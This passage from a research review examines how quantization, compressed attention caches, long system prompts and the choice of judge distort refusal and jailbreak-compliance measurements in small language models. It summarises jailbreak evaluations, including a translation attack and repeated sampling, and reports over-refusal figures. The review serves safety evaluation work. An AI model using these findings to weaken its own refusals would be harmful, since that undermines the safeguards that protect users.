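Kaya's results are another reason for caution about the AWQ and GPTQ losses. Using one program for both the original model and its quantized builds, Kaya found that AWQ raised Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by only 1.0 point and that GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points. In the Banterhearts builds of the same model, refusal fell by more than 20 points. The two projects used different prompts and quantization settings, so the comparison is not conclusive.

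The best test would be to run the 16-bit originals in Transformers with the same prompts, template and decoding settings as the AWQ and GPTQ builds. If Llama-3.2-1B still refused about 94% of harmful requests by the keyword rule, as it did in Ollama, then quantization caused most of the loss in refusals. If it refused only about 30%, then the switch from Ollama to Transformers caused most of it. This should take little extra work, since Kadadekar had already loaded the originals from Hugging Face to examine their internal states. *Technical Report 125* suggests a related test, running a Q4_K_M build in Transformers.

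The repetition figures come from the ordinary tasks, so someone also needs to measure the degeneration rate on the harmful requests. If loops or fragments replaced the missing refusals, the builds would have lost coherence and not necessarily become more compliant with harmful requests.

Kadadekar did find a change in how the builds phrased refusals. Builds that refused less tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. An index based on these changes flagged all ten builds of concern (the nine hidden dangers and one near miss) and rated 23 of the other 35 as low risk. It might help teams decide which builds to test first. But Kadadekar tuned the index on the same builds, and changing the chat template could also alter how refusals begin.

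### Why bits per weight do not predict the outcome

The number of bits mainly determines how large the rounding errors are. By the approximation above, a shift in refusal also depends on how those errors line up with the weights that affect refusal, which can't be determined from the bit count. Kaya's results for different formats illustrate this. The tests are the same as in the previous table of Kaya's results.

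| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, uses the fewest bits per weight in the table. It produced the largest shift in Llama-3.2-3B and almost none in Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model. Its extra half bit per weight over the default format does not explain this, because another Qwen2.5-3B build with smaller blocks and 5.00 bits per weight became 4.1 points more compliant.

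Perplexity does not predict the shifts either. MXFP4 raised perplexity more than any other usable build in the table, including in Qwen2.5-3B, where refusal stayed the same. Conversely, the version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error had a perplexity only about 0.5% above the original's but was already 5.8 points less compliant.

Kaya also found no reliable sign of increased compliance inside the models. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations associated with refusal. The default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal along this direction, as its behaviour would suggest. But MXFP4 moved the same model about three-quarters as far without making it more compliant.

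Quantization can also reduce coherence without changing refusal. On 200 harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B wrote an invented user message after its own answer 10.5% of the time. The cause was the rounded weights rather than a wrong template or stop token, since the fault still occurred in 8.5% of replies when Kaya converted those weights back to a 16-bit format, and the original model never did it. The GPTQ build of the same model was so broken that Kaya excluded it.

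Very low bit widths carry a higher risk, but the effect depends on the model. *Technical Report 134* measured refusals with a keyword rule and found that Llama-3.2-1B refused 93.6% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 90.5% at Q4_K_M and 36.8% at Q2_K. Phi-2 refused 58.6% at 16 bits and 55.0% at Q2_K. These comparisons are cleaner than those with AWQ and GPTQ because every version ran in Ollama.

Llama-3.2-1B's drop at Q2_K may mostly reflect broken text. The judge model, which had to choose between refusal and compliance, still labelled 97.7% of the answers as refusals. The quantized model's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 44% to 4%, far below chance, so it often failed to give a usable answer. Its answers to the harmful requests were probably neither standard refusals nor useful help, though confirming this requires reading them.

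Other audits point to differences between models and builds. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized versions and found no method consistently the safest. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) supplied GGUF builds with compliant openings. According to Kaya's summary, failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

Among the common 4-bit formats, Q4_K_M has the most reassuring results so far. Using a model as the judge, Kadadekar found no change in refusal above 2.7 points in any of six models, which agrees with Kaya's findings. Labels for individual answers still changed on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya did not test Q4_K_M builds calibrated with an importance matrix. A research team should therefore compare the exact build it plans to use with its original, running both in the same program.

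### Quantizing the attention cache

Programs can also compress a model's key-value cache, or KV cache. For each token it reads or writes, the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which attention uses when predicting later tokens. The cache stores these lists so that the program doesn't have to recompute them at every step, and it grows with the length of the text. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 halves the cache's size, and using 4 bits quarters it, whatever the precision of the weights.

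Quantizing the KV cache can weaken refusal even when the model still predicts text well. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. With a low-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusal began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families, and the team found no bit width that was safe for every model.

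A companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, traces these differences to outliers. Each key or value has many components, called channels, and some contain unusually large numbers. If several channels share one scale, a large number in one of them widens the rounding steps for all, just as an outlier does in a block of weights. The effect on refusal depends on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with those that contain the outliers. Giving each channel its own scale reduces the rounding error, and the paper gives a formula for an upper limit on how much difference this can make.

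An 8-bit cache seems less risky for refusal, although the evidence is limited. Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, compared 8-bit and 16-bit caches in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and reported no loss of safety. Some models may be more sensitive than others. In *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, localbench measured how much the models' next-token probabilities changed when the cache was compressed, and found that Gemma 4 was sensitive to compression and Qwen 3.6 was not. These probabilities do not show whether refusal changed.

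Loops in a model with a compressed cache can have another cause. A Hugging Face user named jiguack published a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to loop less, and at first attributed the original model's loops to cache compression, which stored the cache in 4 bits and dropped some earlier tokens. Later, jiguack ran the model with an uncompressed 16-bit cache on 153 mathematics problems. It looped on 48.4% of them, the same rate as with compression.

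The correction rules out the compressed cache as the main cause of those loops, but a test of the cache alone cannot show whether quantized weights contributed. Decoding had a much larger effect. With the uncompressed cache, a repetition penalty of 1.1 cut the loop rate from 48.4% to 12.4% and raised accuracy from 55.6% to 63.4%. The prompts were all 50 to 150 tokens long, so the program compressed only the generated text. The results don't show what happens when the cache also holds a long prompt.

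## Long system prompts on small models

Writing principles of conduct into the system prompt is the easiest of the safety methods described earlier to apply, because it needs no training. A researcher might give one arm three pages of principles and compare it with an arm that has no system prompt, or with a fine-tuned copy of the model that has a one-line prompt. Besides the principles themselves, the long prompt adds perhaps 2,000 tokens, dozens of instructions, and headings and bullet points that the other arm lacks. Any of these could make a small model's output degenerate or change how often it refuses.

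### Too many instructions at once

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while obeying 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word, an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden word. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed all their rules.

| Rules | Qwen 27B | Qwen 35B | Claude Haiku | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
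|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.8% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 35.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| 40 | 9.4% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 31.2% | 23.8% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

The fall to zero exaggerates the decline in rule-following, because an essay fails if it breaks even one rule. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in 60% of essays with 10 rules, 13% with 40 and under 2% with 80.

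Most of the essays also remained readable. A search for long sentences repeated word for word flagged only 72 of 4,800. Forty-three of these, all from the Qwen models, contained a complete essay that followed the structural rules, along with leaked planning notes or a second copy of the essay. Some other Qwen answers looped on a short clause. Overload therefore seems to make models drop instructions far more often than it makes their text unreadable, at least at 27 billion parameters and above.

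Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured dropped instructions and collapses separately. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, had to copy a meaningless stream of words while applying rules such as "replace lake with stone". A program compared each replacement with the correct one. It also recorded collapses, in which the answer skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early. In a collapse the model lost its place, which is different from looping.

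Across 2,958 requests, with 1 to 256 rules and 20 to 10,240 words of text, 33.6% of answers collapsed. Requests with more rules collapsed more often, and all nine with 256 rules did. But those requests also had longer texts. Once Kutomanov accounted for the length v, in words, and the density p, the share of distinct words that had a replacement rule, the number of rules made no difference:

ln(odds of collapse) = −20.0 + 2.40 log₂(v/20) + 12.25 p^0.71.

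If one distinct word in eight has a rule, the formula gives a collapse rate of about 0.5% for a 640-word text and 40% for a 2,560-word text. Each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of an individual replacement being correct by about a third. When the load was otherwise light, the model could apply 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy.

These figures don't predict how often a long system prompt will cause collapse in a safety test. In Kutomanov's task, a longer text also required a longer answer, and the risk of collapse grew as the answer went on, whereas a safety test may combine a long prompt with an answer of only 128 tokens. The study is more useful as an example of confounding, since a researcher who plotted collapses against the number of rules would have attributed an effect of length to the rules.

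A researcher can test for overload by adding harmless rules that a program can check, such as a required closing word. As the number of rules increases, the researcher shortens some filler text to keep the prompt's length fixed. If the answers are coherent but break more of these rules, the model is probably ignoring some of the safety principles too.

### The effect of length alone

Extra text can lower a model's accuracy even if it contains no instructions. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. When the model had to add three numbers from a list, about 7,000 tokens of context cut its accuracy from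 96% to under 40%.

Performance fell even when Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. A common explanation, that the model's attention spreads over the irrelevant text, therefore can't fully explain the drop. With the filler masked, the only difference was that the facts were further from the question. In a safety test, the principles at the start of a long system prompt are similarly far from the user's request.

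The evidence on loops is less direct. In the long-context experiments of *LoopGuard*, attention again locked onto the most recent text, and smaller models fell into loops sooner and more often. But the experiments used greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops, so they are weak evidence about ordinary prompts.

Long prompts also make models more likely to copy from them. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports that with a 64,000-token prompt, 52.7% of the 10-grams in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came directly from the prompt. A detector that looks for repeats within the answer would miss this copied text. If the model copies a principle that includes the words "I cannot help with that", a keyword rule would count the copy as a refusal. Researchers can check for copying by computing the share of an answer's 10-grams that also occur in the system prompt.

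A long context can even cause real refusals. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the same five models descriptions of a fictional world and asked harmless questions that contained a false premise. Qwen 27B declined to answer 0.8% of them with about 2,000 tokens of context and 36.2% with about 128,000. Claude Haiku's rate rose from 0% to 89.6%. The longer contexts far exceed a few pages of principles. But the contexts contained no safety instructions, so a higher refusal rate under a long prompt does not prove that the model is following its principles.

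### Prompts unlike the training data

A small model may have seen few multi-page system prompts in training. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) provides evidence that this causes loops, from a model with 27 billion parameters that reads text byte by byte. The model looped in 20% of samples on one long task in Chinese, and further training that included 200 clean examples with long prompts reduced this to 0%. But on another set of long inputs, similar training only reduced loops from two in ten samples to one in ten, which could easily be chance.

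The paper recommends checking at least ten samples for repetition and reporting how many loop. Ten is still a small number, because if a prompt causes loops 20% of the time, about 11% of ten-sample tests will contain no loops.

The prompt's format can also matter. Eliav wrote the same rules as a Markdown list, plain lines, continuous prose and a table. With 80 rules, Gemini Flash followed 10.7 percentage points fewer of them in prose than in plain lines, and 15.0 points fewer in a table. Many of its answers contained only a fragment of what looked like an internal check of the rules, with no essay. The other four models stayed within 2.5 points of their plain-text results. A researcher can test for this effect by rewriting the principles in a second format and comparing degeneration rates. The two versions should have the same number of tokens, which takes care because Markdown used about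 26% more tokens than plain text in Eliav's documents.

### Templates and programs

Some chat templates have no system role. Depending on the template and the program, a system message may then cause an error, disappear, or end up at the start of the user's message. If it disappears, the arm with principles becomes a second arm without them. Moving the message to the user's turn may also change its effect. Moving 160 rules this way raised the rule-following rate by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B.

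Programs also set their own context limits, often well below what the model supports. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens, the principles take 3,800, the request takes 200 and the researcher allows 512 for the answer. The total is 4,512, which is 416 over the limit. Depending on which program it is, the program may then return an error, end the answer early, or drop the oldest text, which is where the principles are. Eliav avoided this problem by measuring how many tokens each model used and skipping any context that would not fit.

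Two checks catch most of these faults. The first is to print the final string and compare its length in tokens with the prompt length that the program reports. The second is to put one code word at the start of the principles and another at the end, then ask the model for both in a separate test run. A missing first code word suggests that the program cut the prompt, although a weak model may also fail to repeat it.

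A bug in the program that runs a model can look like a weakness of the model itself. In a forum thread from June 2025, *Gemma-3-1b-it having trouble with long promts, unlike VLLM*, a user reports switching an app from vLLM, one such program, to another called MAX. The app then began to produce "The. The. The." instead of coherent answers. The user reproduced the fault with an ordinary passage about the Declaration of Independence, only 710 tokens long, but did not post vLLM's output for the same passage, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a system prompt with a page or two of principles would have been long enough to trigger the fault, and a short prompt might not have revealed it. Running a few long prompts through a second program, with the same weights and template, is an easy way to find such bugs.

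Memory-saving features, including the low-bit caches discussed earlier, need the same check. Some programs shrink the cache by discarding the tokens that receive the least attention. *LoopGuard* found that this can strengthen a loop, because the repeated tokens receive the most attention and so stay in the cache.

### Direct tests on models under 10 billion parameters

Few researchers have tested long safety prompts on small models. No published test seems to give a small model several pages of principles, compare their effect with that of neutral text of equal length, and report a degeneration rate. Researchers usually test short prompts. For example, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses one-paragraph safety prompts for models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

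The closest test comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. They ran Qwen3 models with no safety prompt, with a one-sentence reminder, and with a longer prompt that listed the titles of 21 categories of prohibited content. The reminder alone had a large effect:

| Model | Safety rate, no prompt | Safety rate, reminder | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, reminder |
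|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7% | 77.9% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8% | 88.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |

The longer prompt made the models safer still, but they also refused more harmless requests, often because they wrongly matched a request to one of the listed categories. These results look like an effect of content, but length could also explain them, because a list of 21 titles is much shorter than a few pages of principles and none of the arms contained neutral text.

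Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested short prompts on 13 models, three of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, d′, from its general reluctance to refuse, c. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

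d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

System prompts mainly changed c. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering, while changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fits this pattern. Its safety prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, c fell from 0.44 to −0.04, while d′ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50. More refusals of harmless requests are therefore a normal effect of safety instructions, not a sign that the prompt has damaged the model.

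Longer principles may not add much. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports 86.3% alignment on a robot-safety benchmark with the three-word constitution "Do no harm", and suggests this score may mostly reflect the underlying model. But longer constitutions held up better when an adversarial prompt told the model to swap good and bad.

### A length ladder

Researchers can separate the effect of a system prompt's length from that of its content by running the same model, build and decoding setting with four system prompts: none, a short version of the principles, the full version, and neutral text as long as the full version. The neutral text controls for length, like a placebo arm in training. The table gives an invented example with 200 harmful requests per arm.

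| System prompt | Degenerate answers | Compliance, all answers | Compliance, coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (2%) | 60 (30%) | 31% |
| Short principles | 4 (2%) | 40 (20%) | 20% |
| Long principles | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) | 20% |
| Neutral text, same length | 50 (25%) | 46 (23%) | 31% |

The safety content of the long principles does not explain all of the 15-point fall in compliance between the first and third rows, because the neutral text has no safety content and still lowers compliance by 7 points by breaking answers. Among coherent answers, the short and long principles work equally well, so the extra pages have only added degenerate text. As in the example at the start, this reading assumes that the breakdowns are spread evenly over the requests.

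Other results would point to other causes:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Long principles and neutral text both raise the degeneration rate, and neutral text leaves compliance among coherent answers unchanged | Length breaks the text |
| Both sets of principles lower compliance among coherent answers, and neutral text changes nothing | Content |
| Only the long principles raise the degeneration rate | The number of instructions, the format or the wording |
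| Neutral text changes how often coherent answers refuse | Length affects refusal itself |

If only the long principles cause degenerate output, a fifth arm can test whether the number of instructions is responsible. Its prompt would contain the same number of rules, all harmless, in the same format and at the same total length. Each arm also needs harmless requests, because the degeneration rate on those cannot depend on whether the model was about to refuse.

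The choice of neutral text can affect results. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks along with padding that reached 200,000 tokens or more. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most of a task when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by related encyclopedia articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Random padding also raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate from about 5% to 40% and lowered Grok 4 Fast's from about 80% to about 40% or less. These are large models and extreme lengths, but the ranking suggests using coherent prose without instructions or safety topics. The neutral text should also go in the system prompt, because padding after the task did more damage than padding before it.

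Answer length can also distort the comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that all three of the looping measures it tried largely tracked text length. A fine-tuned model appeared to loop 29 times less than its original, but the difference came entirely from length. If long principles make answers longer, a repeat counter may report more loops even though the model is no more likely to get stuck. Dividing by length did not fix this, so it is safer to compare answers to the same request over the same number of tokens.

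When a study compares a model given written principles in a long prompt with a fine-tuned model given a short one, the researcher should also run the fine-tuned model with the neutral text. Otherwise, only the model with written principles is exposed to the degradation a long prompt can cause, and fine-tuning may look like the better method simply because it produced degenerate output less often.

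## How safety judges score degenerate answers

A degenerate answer affects a safety score only through its label, and the label depends on what the judge checks. Suppose someone asks a small model how to pick the lock on a neighbour's front door. The model answers "To pick the lock, you pick the lock, you pick the lock" and continues like this up to the length limit. Going by their rules or instructions, different judges should treat this answer as follows:

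| Judge | What it checks | Result for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Does the answer contain a refusal phrase? | Complied |
| Model that looks for usable help | Is the answer specific and convincing? | Harmless |
| Safety classifier | Does the answer resemble unsafe text from its training? | Could be either |
| Model that must choose between refusal and compliance | Did the answer decline the request? | Could be either |
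| Model with a third label | Is the answer readable and relevant? | Invalid |

### Keyword rules

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied three judges to the same attacks on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One attack translated each harmful request into four languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back into English. A keyword rule counted 96.0% of its 150 cases as successes, a fine-tuned classifier counted 62.7%, and a Qwen3 model that checked for usable help counted 2.7%. The team read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back. These answers were readable but irrelevant, and a keyword rule scores them the same way it scores a loop.

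Repeated sampling makes the error worse. Nguyen and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B answer each of 50 plain requests 100 times, and counted a request as a success if any of its answers passed. The keyword rule, which had found no successes with one answer per request, now found one for every request. The classifier's success rate was 80% and the Qwen3 judge's was 50%, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The answers that the team inspected included incoherent text containing words from the request.

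A little broken text is enough to cause this. If a share q of answers is degenerate and the judge passes all of them, the chance of at least one false success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

A model that loops 2% of the time and refuses otherwise would appear to comply with 87% of requests after 100 attempts.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Keyword matching overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated negatively with the human ranking, at −0.39.

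### Refusals in unfamiliar words

A keyword rule can also miss a valid refusal whose wording it doesn't cover. Llama-3.2-1B usually began refusals with "I can't assist with", while its GPTQ build more often used "I can't fulfill that". Banterhearts reports that, across the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds of models below 4 billion parameters, refusal rates were 16 to 39 percentage points higher when scored by a model judge than by a rule with about 15 patterns. The gap was widest for the GPTQ build of Phi-2, which refused 3.2% of harmful requests according to the rule and 41.9% according to the judge.

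Banterhearts attributes these gaps to unfamiliar wording, but that can't be the whole explanation if some of the text was broken. The judge had to label every answer as either a refusal or compliance, even if it was a loop or a fragment. The gap was even wider, at 61 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, whose answers were probably neither refusals nor useful help. Agreement between the two methods was also lowest for Q2_K builds, at 63.0% of answers, which Banterhearts attributes to garbled output.

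Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the main judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of a large sample. But Kadadekar gave both models the same two-way choice, so they could both mislabel a looping answer in the same way.

On a test of social bias, the keyword rule erred in the opposite direction. It scored 63.6% of the Phi-2 build's answers as resisting stereotypes, compared with 22.7% under the model judge. Banterhearts suggests that the rule may have counted nonsense as unbiased because nonsense does not endorse the stereotype. The same broken build can therefore look less safe than it is when the rule checks for good behaviour, and safer than it is when the rule checks for bad behaviour.

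### Judges that look for usable help

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure how much an answer would help someone with a harmful goal. A language model decides whether the answer refuses (r = 1 if it does, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8.

The lock-picking loop should get the lowest rating on both scales and therefore a score of 0, even though it is not a refusal. In the comparison with human ratings, answers that people rated completely harmless scored 0.04 on average.

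This judge can still detect harmful instructions that end in a loop. If the judge gives a 4 for specificity because of the useful part, and the broken ending lowers the convincingness rating to 3, the score is 0.625, which would count as a success under the 0.5 cutoff that Nguyen and colleagues used.

The score combines willingness with ability, so it does not measure willingness alone. Souly and colleagues showed this with Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to drop its safety behaviour. Because Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, a jailbreak cannot make it more willing. Yet the jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to respond tended to lower Dolphin's scores, because they made its answers worse. Quantization or fine-tuning that damages a small model's text without making it less willing would also lower its score, making the model look safer.

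### Safety classifiers and single-letter answers

A trained classifier is harder to predict because nobody wrote down a rule for it to follow. The most detailed evidence comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who fine-tuned four chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used five harmless datasets:

- Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers
- GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems
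- Science10k, which contains science questions with written reasoning
- ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers
- BoolQ, which contains true-or-false questions about short passages

The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested 400 versions, produced with four LoRA settings and five passes through each dataset. The safety test had 1,840 harmful questions from four collections. Llama Guard 3 judged whether answers were harmful, and the SORRY-Bench evaluator checked whether they contained content that could directly help with the request.

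Models trained on ARC and BoolQ overfit to the answer format and often used it for the safety questions. One Llama-3.1-8B version replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. Llama Guard gave the same label to many of the single-character answers from a Qwen3-4B version trained on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider "safe" the better label for such replies, and conclude that the unsafe labels reflected the models' lack of ability rather than unsafe behaviour.

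The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful. For each fine-tuned model, it uses the version with the best accuracy on the training task. SafeLoRA is a variant of LoRA meant to preserve safety. It compares the chat model with its base version, which has learned only to predict the next token, to estimate which directions in the weights carry safety training. It then projects some of the LoRA changes onto those directions.

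| Model | Before | ARC | ARC with SafeLoRA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 18.6% | 7.1% |

Training on ARC or BoolQ pushes models towards answers with almost no content, so these figures do not reliably show that ARC makes Qwen3-4B much more dangerous or that BoolQ makes it much safer. SafeLoRA's apparent success on ARC is also doubtful. It cut Qwen3-4B's unsafe rate by 43 points, but it also kept the answers more coherent, so part of the drop may have come from giving Llama Guard readable answers to judge.

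Vishnubhotla and colleagues think the classifier failed because a harmful question followed by a one-letter answer was unlike its training data. The classifier may also have reacted to the question, because the answer contained so little to judge. A researcher could test this by pairing the same letter with harmless questions. If the label changes, the classifier is mostly judging the question.

Some one-word answers have meaning, however. One test question asked whether women are really smart enough for high-level jobs, and "False" would be a readable and offensive reply.

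The SORRY-Bench evaluator should make the opposite mistake on these models. A single letter can't help with a request, so under the evaluator's instructions it counts as non-compliance. The team compared the two judges mainly on models trained on Alpaca, which were much less likely to write incoherent answers. Even for those models, the harmfulness and compliance rates sometimes moved in opposite directions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth pass through the data while the compliance rate rose. The judges agreed more on larger models, perhaps because those models gave more coherent answers.

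The paper recommends reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity would have exposed the single-letter answers, but repetitive loops lower it, so evaluations also need to count repetitions. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), two weak model families, Dolly and Fox, got excellent perplexity and coherence scores because they repeated themselves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the training task. A model that answers only in letters would then get multiple-choice safety questions, which it can answer properly.

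### A separate label for broken text

Studies that cover several languages often use a third label, because models tend to write worse text in languages they were trained on less. The judge prompt in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an answer as invalid if it is not a natural sentence or is irrelevant to the question. The prompt also instructs the judge to disregard harmful content in the question, and this instruction might have helped with the single-letter answers.

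These definitions overlap because the same prompt defines an answer as safe if it contains no unsafe content. Most loops contain none, so they can be both safe and invalid. The judge may choose only one label, and the prompt gives no order of priority. The invalid label also covers fluent answers to the wrong question, so the invalid rate doesn't measure how often answers are degenerate.

A third label helps only if the final figures take it into account. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) labelled answers in ten languages as safe, unsafe or invalid, but reported only the unsafe rates. They say they discarded the invalid answers, but these apparently stayed in the total and lowered the unsafe rate just as refusals did. All their unsafe rates on 200 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, are multiples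 of half a percentage point, as they would be if the team had divided by 200 every time.

This could affect the paper's surprising finding that Telugu was among the least safe languages for plain requests but the safest under both jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand complicated jailbreaks better in languages they know well. A rise in invalid Telugu answers under the jailbreaks would produce the same pattern, and unsafe rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The team acknowledges that excluding invalid answers may hide some findings where such answers are common.

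*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gave the judge separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish mixed with harmful content. Each model answered each of 90 prompts 100 times at temperature 0. The table compares Gemma 3N E4B with GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions of failure. Answers with the mixed label count as harmful under all three.

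| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma wrote practically none. Gemma does worse under every definition of failure, but the gap shrinks from a factor of 11 to a factor of 2.5 when gibberish counts as a failure.

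The labels also help explain why GPT-OSS-20B seemed to become safer at higher temperatures. Under the broadest definition of failure, its failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Harmful answers and other non-refusals accounted for only 1.7 percentage points at temperature 0, so most of the drop must have come from fewer gibberish answers.

### Whether a degenerate answer is safe

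The argument for scoring a degenerate answer as "safe" is that an answer must be usable to cause harm. The looping text in the opening example would not help anyone pick a lock. Souly and colleagues describe an answer without specific or convincing information as "just as useless as a refusal", which is true for the person reading that one answer. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* similarly finds that small models' limited ability to write coherent, detailed text greatly reduces the practical harm of their jailbroken answers.

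A refusal is some evidence of what the model will do next time, but a loop is very little evidence. If someone raises the temperature, adds a repetition penalty, fixes the chat template or downloads a build with more bits, a model that refused will probably still refuse, while one that looped might refuse or might write the instructions. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found a related pattern in models that read images. Models that understood the prompt better tended to have higher attack success rates, and some of the weaker models had seemed safe only because they did not understand the request.

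A loop is also less useful to the user than a refusal. A good refusal may give a helpline number to someone who writes about wanting to hurt themselves, while a loop offers them no help. The judge in *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, gives its top quality score only to fluent answers or clearly communicated safety boundaries, and it lowers the score for repetition.

The two sides are making claims about different things, the text and the model. It is fair to call a degenerate answer "safe", but the answer doesn't show that the model is safe. The right label therefore depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

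| Purpose | Treatment of degenerate answers |
|---|---|
| Estimating how often one build, at its normal settings, gives users harmful content | Count as harmless and keep in the total |
| Training a filter that blocks bad answers | Block |
| Deciding whether a build is reliable enough to use | Count as failures |
| Finding out whether a safety method changed what a model is willing to do | Count as neither refusal nor compliance, and report separately |

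Atil and colleagues used two of these treatments in one paper. They left invalid answers out of the unsafe count but treated them as unsafe when training a filter, since users would not want those answers either. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting numbers are not comparable.

A researcher can keep all four options open by recording separately whether an answer is coherent, whether it refuses and whether it gives usable harmful help. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) records the last two separately. Its judge can answer yes to both, for example when a model declines and then gives the instructions anyway. If the program cannot read a verdict, it leaves the verdict missing instead of counting it as a refusal. The lock-picking loop should get a no on both questions. However, the study's definition of refusal includes deflecting the request, and a judge might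 count a loop as deflection, so the judge's instructions should state that broken text is not a refusal.

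## How unequal degeneration biases a comparison between methods

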